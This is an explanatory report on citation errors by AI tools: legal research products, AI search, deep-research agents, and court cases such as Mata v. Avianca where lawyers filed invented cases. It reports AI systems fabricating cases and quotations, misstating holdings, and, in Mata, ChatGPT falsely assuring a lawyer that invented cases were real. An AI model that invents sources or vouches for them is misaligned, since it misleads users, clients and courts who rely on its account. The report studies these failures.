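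The graders counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims. This included answers that presented outdated law as current. Lexis+ AI, for example, presented the rule from *Arturo D.* as valid and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overturned it. The graders counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

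One of Westlaw's errors concerned *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a 2007 case about the virtual world *Second Life*:

1. The tool found a real decision that dealt with the right subject.
2. In the passage it cited, the court was recounting the background to the dispute: "Linden announced that it would recognize participants' full intellectual property protection". Linden Research, the defendant, was the company making this promise.
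3. The tool kept most of those words but changed who was acting. It wrote that "the court recognized participants' full intellectual property protection" for digital content in the game.
4. It attached the correct citation to this sentence.

The change of subject also changed the meaning of the verb, because a company that recognises its customers' rights is announcing a policy, while a court that does so may be creating a precedent. A lawyer who relied on the answer would have told a judge that a federal court had decided something it had not. To catch the mistake, the lawyer would have to read the decision and notice who was making the promise, because the case exists and a search of the decision would find the key phrase.

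The tool cited a passage that contradicted its own claim, so missing knowledge can't explain this error. Magesh and colleagues call it a reasoning error and found at least one such error in 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, although the documents Westlaw retrieved often seemed relevant. Poor retrieval was a more common problem for Lexis+ AI. It contributed to 47% of that tool's hallucinated answers, while reasoning errors contributed to 28%, and an answer could have several causes. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term that sounds similar.

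Agreeing with the user caused few of the hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues listed it as a cause in 6% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 3% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and none of those from Westlaw. The tools were most accurate on the questions with a false premise.

Westlaw sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the text first, then added citations in a second pass, leaving out any case its database had flagged as no longer valid. They could not confirm this from outside. If so, a safeguard against citing bad law removed citations from the claims that most needed checking.

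SourceCheckup, a study published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tested whether the sources cited in chatbots' medical answers supported the statements in them. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, valid links did not ensure fully supported answers, even when the models retrieved documents before answering. The article adds that a source can support a claim and still be unsuitable for the person asking. For instance, a page may give the correct adult dose of a drug when the patient is a child. Many patients lack the time, training or database access to check the sources.

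### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

These results can't be ranked to show that legal tools are the most reliable and news search the least, for the reasons shown in the table.

| Study | What it counts | What counts as an error | Judges | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentences | No full support from the cited pages, or no citation | Paid annotators | 48.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Citations | The page does not support the sentence | Paid annotators | 25.5% |
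| CJR | Answers to "which article is this from?" | Wrong article, publisher or link | Tow Center researchers | Over 60% |
| EBU | Whole answers | A significant sourcing problem, including no sources | Broadcasters' journalists | 31% |
| Magesh and colleagues | Whole answers | A false statement or an unsupportive source | Graders with legal training | 17% to 33% |

An engine's error rate can be several times higher when errors are counted by answer rather than by sentence. Suppose an engine writes ten-sentence answers, and each sentence has an independent 5% chance of misrepresenting its source. The error rate is 5% by sentence but about 40% by answer (1 − 0.95^10), because an answer counts as wrong if it contains even one misrepresentation.

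Longer answers do worse when researchers count every answer with at least one mistake as wrong, because there are more opportunities to make one. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and Magesh and colleagues give this difference as one reason for Westlaw's higher error rate.

The studies also define errors differently. Liu and colleagues count a true sentence without a citation as a failure, and the EBU can count it as a sourcing problem. Magesh and colleagues would call an answer made up of such sentences incomplete, so much of what lowered YouChat's recall to 11.1% would not count as hallucination under their definition. They also count a false statement as an error even if the cited page contains it, which Liu and colleagues do not. Copilot's outdated answer about NATO would therefore pass Liu and colleagues' test of citation support but fail the legal test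 used by Magesh and colleagues.

Counting refusals in the total can reverse the ranking of products within one study. Across all questions, Ask Practical Law AI had a hallucination rate close to that of Lexis+ AI. But it searches only guidance articles written by Thomson Reuters's lawyers, and it left 62% of the questions without a complete answer. It answered 19% accurately, so about half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. The EBU avoids this problem by leaving refusals out of its total.

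The studies also used different kinds of questions. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones and warn that their rates are not estimates of how often lawyers encounter errors in daily work. The EBU's questions came from audiences, and some were as simple as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

For the same reasons, the figures can't be used to show a trend. Amani and colleagues found 30 to 46% of claims supported in 2026, compared with 51.5% of sentences in the 2023 test, but AI search engines did not necessarily get worse. Amani and colleagues checked each claim against only the link beside it, while Liu and colleagues judged whole sentences against all the pages cited in them.

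### Company replies and later versions

The Tow Center asked for comment from all the companies whose tools it had tested, but only OpenAI and Microsoft answered. OpenAI said it had worked with partners to improve the accuracy of citations and would keep improving its search results. Microsoft said it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers. According to CJR, neither company addressed the specific findings.

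Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had made strong claims for their legal tools before Magesh and colleagues published. A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool "to nearly zero". The disagreement with Magesh and colleagues is partly about what "hallucination" means, since the executive seems to have meant only invented cases, statutes and regulations. That definition would exclude the error about *Second Life*, because both the case and the citation were real.

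The best evidence of improvement comes from the BBC, which has run its test twice. In its first study, published in February 2025, almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, according to DW, Germany's international broadcaster. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in that study to 37% among the BBC's answers in the EBU study a few months later. The comparison is imperfect because the second round switched to the free versions of the products. Refusals fell from 3% to 0.5% over the same period, so the improvement did not come from declining more questions. DW's project page, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, says the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

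The legal results are older, from questions Magesh and colleagues ran between March and May 2024. They noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing even during that time. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because it seems to describe earlier versions of the products. A new test would need new questions, because the companies received all 202 original questions when the researchers typed them into the products. Magesh and colleagues warn that a company could correct its answers to those questions without making its tool more reliable on others.

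## How reliable are the citations in deep-research reports?

Most links in deep-research reports lead to real pages on the right subject, but those pages often don't support the claims attached to them. In most tests of leading models and products since 2025, roughly 40 to 80% of citations supported their claims. That share depends on both the model and the software that searches, takes notes and assembles the report.

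### Invented web addresses

Rao and colleagues checked about 23,000 links from two deep-research agents and eight models with ordinary web search. The links came from answers to DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Depending on the system, between 3.0% and 13.3% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, so they had probably never worked. The rate was 10.7% for the two agents together and 4.8% for the other models.

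Google's Gemini agent accounts for this gap. It had a rate of 13.3% and supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight models with ordinary search. The comparison therefore doesn't show that deep research in general leads to more invented addresses. It may have done so for Google's agent, since Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search had a rate of only 4.8%. The Gemini agent also gave about 113 links per report, so an average report would contain around 15 invented addresses. A report from OpenAI's agent, with about 41 links, would contain one or two.

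The archive also hints at where a system gets its links. About 10% of the OpenAI agent's links were dead, but two thirds of those had once worked, as expected if the agent took them from a slightly outdated search index. Four of OpenAI's ordinary search models together had about 110 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues think this pattern fits addresses that the models made up without relying on search results. But it is odd that none of the links had simply expired, and there may be a simpler explanation. For example, if the models added a tracking code to each address, the archive might not have matched it to a saved page.

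Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but the true rates could be higher or lower. They call them lower bounds partly because they did not count links whose servers blocked automated requests. But when they opened 383 such links in a real browser, nearly all belonged to working sites, so leaving these links out can't have hidden many invented addresses. They also counted failed connections as dead links, which could have raised the rates, since about half of the 65 they rechecked led to working sites. Excluding three systems could have lowered the rates. Every address from those systems had counted as invented, and they were left out because this pattern suggested that no real search had taken place.

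In a second test, with questions from experts in 32 fields, dead links were most common in theology (11.4%) and least common in business (5.4%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 17.4% in medicine and 4.0% in mathematics. These figures include expired links and come from the search tools' records, so some of the links may never have appeared in an answer.

Dead links are easy to detect automatically. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program, urlhealth, that labels a link as live, expired, probably invented or unknown. They let three models use it on 435 of the expert questions to replace bad links before finishing their answers. According to the paper's main figures, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

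The figure for GPT-5.1 understates its share of dead links. The paper's breakdown of the model's final links lists 0.6% as expired and 1.8% as probably invented, for a total of 2.4%. The program also labelled 10 to 20% of each model's final links as unknown, usually because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors. In a browser check of similar links, 11% of the unknown ones were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to each model's share of dead links. Even so, the models had removed most of the links that the program could identify as dead.

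The tool helps only if the model acts on its results. In an early trial, the much smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

A link checker doesn't test whether a page supports a claim, so it will pass an invented quotation, a wrong date or a misattributed finding as long as the link opens. It could also make some errors harder to notice, because a model that has to replace a dead link might substitute any working page on the subject, which would turn a fabricated citation into a misrepresented source. Rao and colleagues did not measure how well the citations supported the claims before and after the corrections, so it is unclear how often this happens.

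### Real pages that do not support the claim

*Cited but Not Verified*, published in May 2026, found one dead link in 2,159 checks of GPT-5.4's citations, but the cited page supported the claim only 47.7% of the time.

Six researchers at the consultancy PwC ran the study. They gave 14 models a web-search agent of their own design, with instructions on how to cite and how much to search, and asked for reports on questions from two public benchmarks. A program then split the reports into sentences, paired each sentence with its links and put every pair through three tests:

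- **Link works:** the program could open the page.
- **Page is relevant:** an LLM judge decided that the page was on the same topic as the claim.
- **Page supports the claim:** the judge checked the claim's facts, numbers and dates against the page.

These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
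| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

At least 46% of GPT-5.4's citations lead to a relevant page but fail the support test, as do at least about 19% of Claude Opus 4.5's. These minimums are the second score minus the third.

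The judge passed a claim if the page supported it or was consistent with it, and failed it if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the judge uncertain. The results therefore don't distinguish a report that reverses a source's findings from one that cites the wrong page for a true statement.

Some of the failures may also come from the method. For the relevance test, the researchers cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, or about 800 words. The paper does not say whether they did the same for the support test. If they did, a claim taken from the middle of a long government report would fail even if the model had quoted it perfectly.

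The way the program pairs sentences with links could lower the scores too. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. If a paragraph makes four claims and ends with a link that supports only the last one, the program records three failures, although a human reader might say that the first three claims had no citation.

The paper doesn't name the judge, so a reader can't tell whether it graded models from its own developer. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand but did not report how often they agreed with it. The paper describes 130 questions, but each model may have been tested on only 30, because the share of questions for which it produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth. PwC did not develop any of the models, but its researchers recommend their own framework as a safeguard, which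 gives them some interest in a striking result.

Most of these choices would tend to lower the scores, but strictness alone can't explain why Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38 points higher than GPT-5 Mini under the same rules. Citation style might explain part of the gap, since a model that puts one link at the end of each paragraph would lose more points than one that cites every sentence.

### Finished products and other tests

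Finished products have done better in some tests. In *ReportBench*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked AI systems to write literature surveys on 100 topics taken from published surveys. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they found that the sources matched 78.9% of the cited statements from OpenAI's deep-research agent and 72.9% of those from Google's. Each report had about 90 cited statements, so there were still around 19 mismatches in an average report from OpenAI's agent and 26 in one from Google's.

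Differences in judging may explain part of the gap from the PwC results. In *ReportBench*, the judge first searched the full page for the passage closest to the claim and then compared the two, which makes it easier to find support in a long document.

The software around the model also matters. OpenAI's agent ran on the o3 model. When Li and colleagues gave o3 basic search tools and a limit of five tool calls, only 31.4% of its cited statements matched their sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.2% with the same tools, compared with 72.9% for Google's agent. Li and colleagues suspect that the companies added a separate writing stage or trained their models further for this task. GPT-5.4's low score in PwC's agent is therefore weak evidence about any product that OpenAI builds on that model.

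In one report from the *ReportBench* test, OpenAI's agent credited "Kulkarni et al. (2025)" with a method for training models to write database queries. The paper it cited describes the method, but none of its authors is named Kulkarni. Someone with that name had published other work on the same subject, which the report did not cite. Li and colleagues think the model may have seen that work in training.

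Other benchmarks give broadly similar results. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across AI search engines and deep-research agents. Rao and colleagues report that OpenAI's agent scored 78% on DeepResearch Bench's citation test, almost the same as in *ReportBench*. They also describe *DRACO*, a 2026 benchmark by Zhong and colleagues with 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

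Some open-source agents rarely cite specific sources, and *DREAM* (2026) gave two of them citation scores close to zero for this reason. One of the two ran on Claude Opus 4.6, whose citations had held up 54.2% of the time in PwC's agent. The two tests score citations differently, but the contrast again suggests that a system's underlying model is a poor predictor of how well the system will cite.

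Most of these products and models now have successors, which new benchmarks don't always include. *DRBench Pro* (2026), for instance, still compares OpenAI's o3 agent with Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. Newer models don't necessarily cite better. In the PwC test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points lower than Opus 4.5 on citation support, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4.5.

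### More searching, less support

The PwC researchers also tested whether citations improve when a model does more research. They limited the number of tool calls, such as web searches, to seven levels between 2 and 150. The table shows how often the cited page supported the claim:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
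| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average drop was 42 percentage points, which the paper writes as 42%. The scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% at every level, so the decline would not have shown up in either.

*Cited but Not Verified* attributes the decline to information overload, meaning that a model combining many pages is more likely to confuse what each one said. But the researchers did not hold the length of the reports or the difficulty of the claims constant, so other explanations are possible. A model that can make only two calls may write a short report and take its few claims directly from one or two pages. With more material, it may attempt broader claims that no single page contains.

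The starting points are also uncertain, because the paper doesn't give the number of citations at each level. The percentages at two calls could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and five for Claude Opus 4.6. If the counts were that low, changing one or two verdicts would noticeably change the size of the fall.

The results in *ReportBench* are a reason not to generalise from this experiment. OpenAI's agent searches over many steps, yet its citations were accurate more than twice as often as those of o3 with a limit of five calls. More searching may make citations less accurate in a simple agent but do less harm in a system designed to keep track of its sources.

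### Where the errors enter

Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors backwards through three open-source agents. They started with sentences in the finished report that lacked proper support and compared them with the material given to the orchestrator, the model that assembles the report. If that material supported a sentence and the orchestrator had kept the right citations, they compared the material with what the previous model had received. They continued until they found a fault or reached an original web page.

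They also tested samples of each model's work separately. The table gives the share of sampled items with a fault in either the content or the citations. A dash means the system has no such step or the researchers did not test it.

| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
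| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft of the report | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's final text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Models were fairly reliable when they condensed a single page and much less reliable when they combined several. The number of pages may not be the only reason, because different steps can use different models. In AI-Q, a small Nvidia model writes the researcher's notes and GPT-5.2 writes the final text. TrajectoryKit uses one small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every step, and its final text was the worst of the three. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the model matters more than the step it performs, but they did not test this by swapping models.

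The orchestrator made 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q, and many of its errors were omissions. In about 48% of them, it repeated a properly cited point but dropped the citation. In one report, it paraphrased Warren Buffett's 1992 letter to Berkshire Hathaway shareholders without giving a source, although the researcher's notes had cited the letter. Only 30% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its material did not support.

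The method also tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator, because it checks the orchestrator first and stops once it finds a fault. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the whole error to the orchestrator. Earlier steps may therefore have contributed to more than the remaining 15% of errors.

One AI-Q report cited three real articles for a claim that a search tool had invented. The tool summarised several pages about a new US Space Force office for operations between the Earth and the Moon. It added that the office would share its tracking data with NASA and other partners through joint databases, a claim found in none of the pages. The researcher repeated the point about databases and attached links to two articles. The orchestrator then wrote of plans to put the data into shared databases and cited three articles about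 the office or its technology. Neither the researcher nor the orchestrator had distorted what it received, so comparing either one's output with its input would not have revealed the error.

In another case, rewriting made an error harder to spot. The researcher invented commands for scheduling capacity on Google's cloud service and cited Google's real documentation. The orchestrator replaced the commands with a general remark about scheduling and kept the citation, which removed the details an engineer might have recognised as false.

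TrajectoryKit's errors were more serious. About 95% of them were unsupported claims, and the orchestrator repeatedly cited sources for precise statistics it had made up. Its citation recall was 7.1%, compared with 58.7% for AI-Q and 28.5% for MS-Agent. Even so, its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of overall quality.

### Fixes that need no retraining

Besides training models with rewards for accurate citations, developers can change what a model reads and the instructions it receives. Hirsch and colleagues separately tested two such changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's error-prone notes with the original extracts from the pages. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

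| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Page extracts in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Extra instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points without making the reports worse overall. The standard errors on recall are three to four points, though, so chance could explain some or all of the gains. Comparing results on the same questions before and after each change would give a clearer answer, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

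AI-Q's original instructions may have caused some of the unsupported text, because they told the orchestrator to fall back on a best-effort analysis when the search tools returned too little. A model that follows this instruction will write something even without a source, and the reader may see the result as a failure to cite. A new sentence placed directly after the instruction limited it.

After the fix, dropped citations fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation faults of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%. Incomplete citations and reliance on uncited notes therefore made up a larger share of errors than before. Part of the reason may be that the model began attaching sources that covered only some of what it wrote.

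Showing a model more of each source also seems to make its citations more reliable. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) used Qwen3-4B, a small model that runs on a laptop, to write cited briefs on 63 research questions. When the model was given the first 400 characters of each source it had retrieved, an automatic judge found support for 45% of its cited claims. With 1,500 characters, the share rose to 58%, and most of that gain came between 400 and 800 characters.

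The effect was larger when Chaganti gave the model the papers that human experts had cited on the same question, with support rising from 37% to 58%. At 1,500 characters, the model therefore supported its claims equally well with either set of papers. But when it relied on its own search, it cited only about 40% of the experts' sources, regardless of how much of each paper it saw. A brief can therefore represent its sources correctly and still miss most of the important research.

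A second automatic judge also found an improvement, with support rising from 44% to 61% on retrieved sources, but the two judges disagreed on a quarter of individual claims and no human checked their verdicts. The first 400 characters of a paper contain little more than the title and the start of the abstract, so the model may have improved because it could read the findings rather than because it had more text. The result comes from one small model, and about 42% of its cited claims still had no support at the highest setting.

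Chaganti's result is compatible with the PwC experiment, since a model can benefit from reading more of each page and still struggle to combine more pages. Earlier evidence is mixed, however. *WebCiteS*, a 2024 study that Chaganti cites, found that citations got worse when models received full pages instead of selected snippets.

After the model had written the briefs, Chaganti also tried removing claims that failed an automatic check. This raised support from 44% to 69%, but the share of the experts' sources that the briefs cited fell from 39% to 27%.

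## What has happened when invented cases reached the courts?

Courts in dozens of countries have dealt with filings that cite cases invented by AI. Fines in the United States are usually a few thousand dollars, but some lawyers have lost the right to appear in a court for months or years, and one client lost its case. The same filings often misquote or misdescribe real cases, and courts find those errors harder to police.

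### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the suit because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, sets a two-year deadline for such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. He normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

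Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) quoted Schwartz's prompts in his sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to "argue that" bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and it answered in general terms without citing any cases. He then asked it to "provide case law in support", "show me specific holdings" (the points of law that courts decided) and "show me more cases". Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up".

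ChatGPT gave Schwartz only summaries and excerpts, and he cited the cases without reading any of the decisions in full. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who was admitted to practise in that court, read the brief for style, signed it and filed it on 1 March. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases and that the few they found did not support Mata's argument. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew the brief.

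In April the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies of the decisions. He filed excerpts, including several that ChatGPT had written. One, from a supposed appeal court decision called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then switched to Anish Varghese, who had missed a flight because of overbooking. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Some of the decisions cited in *Varghese* were also invented, while others were real but did not contain the words quoted from them or discuss the point at issue.

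Schwartz had searched for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* and the other cases were real. ChatGPT replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that the others were real too and available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. In May he gave the court screenshots of these answers, as if they had misled him before he filed. In June he said that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, and that the answers had confirmed his suspicions about ChatGPT. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

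Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real is a poor check, because the models Xu and colleagues tested did worse than random guessing.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under this rule, anyone who files a paper in federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their claims are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The lawyers also had to write to Mata and to every real judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem in March or April.

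On the same day, Castel dismissed Mata's suit, ruling that bankruptcy could not pause the treaty's deadline. Schwartz had therefore asked ChatGPT for cases supporting a rule that the court rejected, and few real ones may have existed.

The case received wide publicity, and the programmer Simon Willison hoped it would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. Willison (2025) called that hope naive two years later in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about a growing list of similar incidents.

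### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla imposed a much heavier sanction in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. Flycatcher had sued Affable Avenue and many other defendants over alleged trademark infringement and the sale of stolen goods. In June 2025, Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, found at least 13 cases in the brief that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman quoted.

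MacMull wrote to Feldman before telling the court. Feldman promised corrections but gave no date, and he asked MacMull to check the new draft. When Failla ordered Feldman to explain, he sent a florid response about the scribes of ancient Assyria. It attributed a quotation to *Mata* that does not appear in that decision, and Failla traced the quotation to a law firm's online article about the decision. In August Feldman filed another brief that cited a nonexistent *Himmelstein* decision, although he had cited the real *Himmelstein* case correctly in earlier papers.

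At a hearing that month, Failla said that a quarter of the cases in Feldman's first brief did not exist. Feldman corrected her: "Fourteen out of 60". By his own account, he had found cases through Google and the research service vLex, then put the brief through three rounds of review by AI programs. He had not checked all the citations himself, and the AI reviews, if they took place, either missed the invented cases or added them. Feldman suggested that the reviews had introduced the errors, but Failla found this explanation incoherent and concluded that he had used AI to generate the citations and never verified them.

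Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on the merits of its defence. She wrote that a client is bound by what its lawyer does, and that lesser sanctions would not be enough because Feldman had kept filing false citations after several warnings.

In October 2026 Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs for MacMull's work, according to The National Law Review (2026). Feldman had argued that the work was unnecessary, but Failla replied that courts depend on lawyers to report faulty citations in their opponents' filings. She did cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman practised alone and had limited means. The award gives other lawyers a financial reason to check their opponents' citations.

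### The database of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has collected decisions of this kind since April 2023. His collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He invites readers to send him cases he has missed.

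The database has grown quickly. The table combines Charlotin's count with figures from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025), The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) and Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data.

| Date | Cases listed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 | The Decoder |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
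| June 2026 | 1,600 | The Straits Times |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill AI |

The June total covered 35 countries. By October, 1,492 of the cases came from the United States. About 59% of these involve people who represented themselves, and most of the rest involve lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, with another 361 by early October 2026.

These counts don't give an error rate because nobody knows how many court filings people have written with AI. The total could rise because more people use AI, judges check more closely, or more readers send in cases, even if each filing became more reliable. The database also misses every invented case that nobody noticed, and one entry may cover a single false citation or dozens.

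Not every entry led to a sanction. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Charlotin marks 116 as leading to a professional sanction, and Vaquill AI found that 158 involved a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000, but that figure combines fines with awards of legal fees.

The database can't show whether specialised legal tools are more reliable than ordinary chatbots, although The Straits Times reports that the data suggest they are. Only 117 of the 587 entries name a tool. About half of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, perhaps only because most lawyers use them. Roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, and Magesh and colleagues found that such products hallucinate too.

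Charlotin labels the errors in many entries by kind. For *Mata* he lists ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented cases and one false quotation, so eight of the 18 errors in the best-known example of invented citations were of other kinds. Vaquill AI gives no totals by kind for the whole database. Even a full tally would cover only the errors that judges chose to describe, and judges don't describe all kinds equally.

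### Real cases with false holdings

In April 2026 Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein fined a New York lawyer, Tricia Lindsay, $2,500 in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes his order at length. Gorenstein counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find a case by that name, or if the case was not at the citation Lindsay gave and was irrelevant to her point.

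He did not count real cases on the right subject whose holdings Lindsay had "completely mischaracterized" towards the fine, though he called such citations grossly misleading and "perhaps deserving of sanctions". Under this rule, a lawyer who cites a real custody case for the opposite of what it decided has not fabricated a citation.

Courts have practical reasons to draw the line there. Anyone can find out in minutes that a case does not exist, and no honest reading of the law can excuse citing it. It is harder to show that a lawyer has misrepresented a holding, because a judge must read the decision and rule out a merely generous interpretation, and lawyers routinely stretch precedents. Castel cites an earlier ruling that "merely incorrect legal statements" do not violate Rule 11. He also mentions a lawyer who cut words from a quotation in a way that changed or misrepresented a court's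 holding. The appeal court admonished that lawyer in 2013 but did not sanction him.

Opponents may also miss these errors or not bother to report them. In a dispute involving IBSpot.com, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places where IBSpot.com's lawyers had misquoted an authority, cited one that did not support the point, or relied on one from the wrong jurisdiction. The judge waited to see how the other side would respond, and its lawyers pointed out one nonexistent quotation.

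In May 2026 Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. was deciding a motion in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, a personal injury case in Louisiana, when he noticed seven quotations that either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. The plaintiff's lawyer, Wilkins, had written the brief with Claude. According to The Straits Times, a law clerk had caught other false quotations in the first draft. Wilkins told Claude about the errors, asked it to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

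The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) reports that Claude invented more material when Wilkins used it to repair the brief. Edwards found it "difficult to fathom" how Wilkins could have trusted Claude with the repair. He fined Wilkins $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but also granted part of the motion. The Straits Times does not report whether Claude had the text of the decisions. Without that text, Claude could only have replaced the false quotations with new guesses, however clearly Wilkins had explained the problem.

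False quotations have appeared in several other briefs written with AI. The same month, a lawyer for a former Homeland Security official apologised for "phantom" quotations in a motion he had drafted with Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). He blamed tight deadlines. In March, a North Carolina federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience announced his resignation over a brief with fabricated quotations and misrepresented holdings, according to The National Law Review.

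Some courts punish fabricated and misrepresented citations together. In March 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each for more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations, and made them pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court did not expressly find that AI had produced the fakes. The court did not need that finding because it held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation, whatever its origin.

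### Sanctions, rules and the judges' own mistakes

Penalties depend heavily on how a lawyer behaves after the error is discovered, so their size is a poor guide to how badly the AI tool performed. Vaquill AI quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeal court, as saying that it would probably have imposed a sanction of less than $2,500 if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. A Colorado lawyer discovered his fake cases before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. He received a suspension of a year and a day, most of it stayed. In an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the fake citations but kept the statements of law those citations had supported. The court called this a coverup, and the resulting payments exceeded $110,000.

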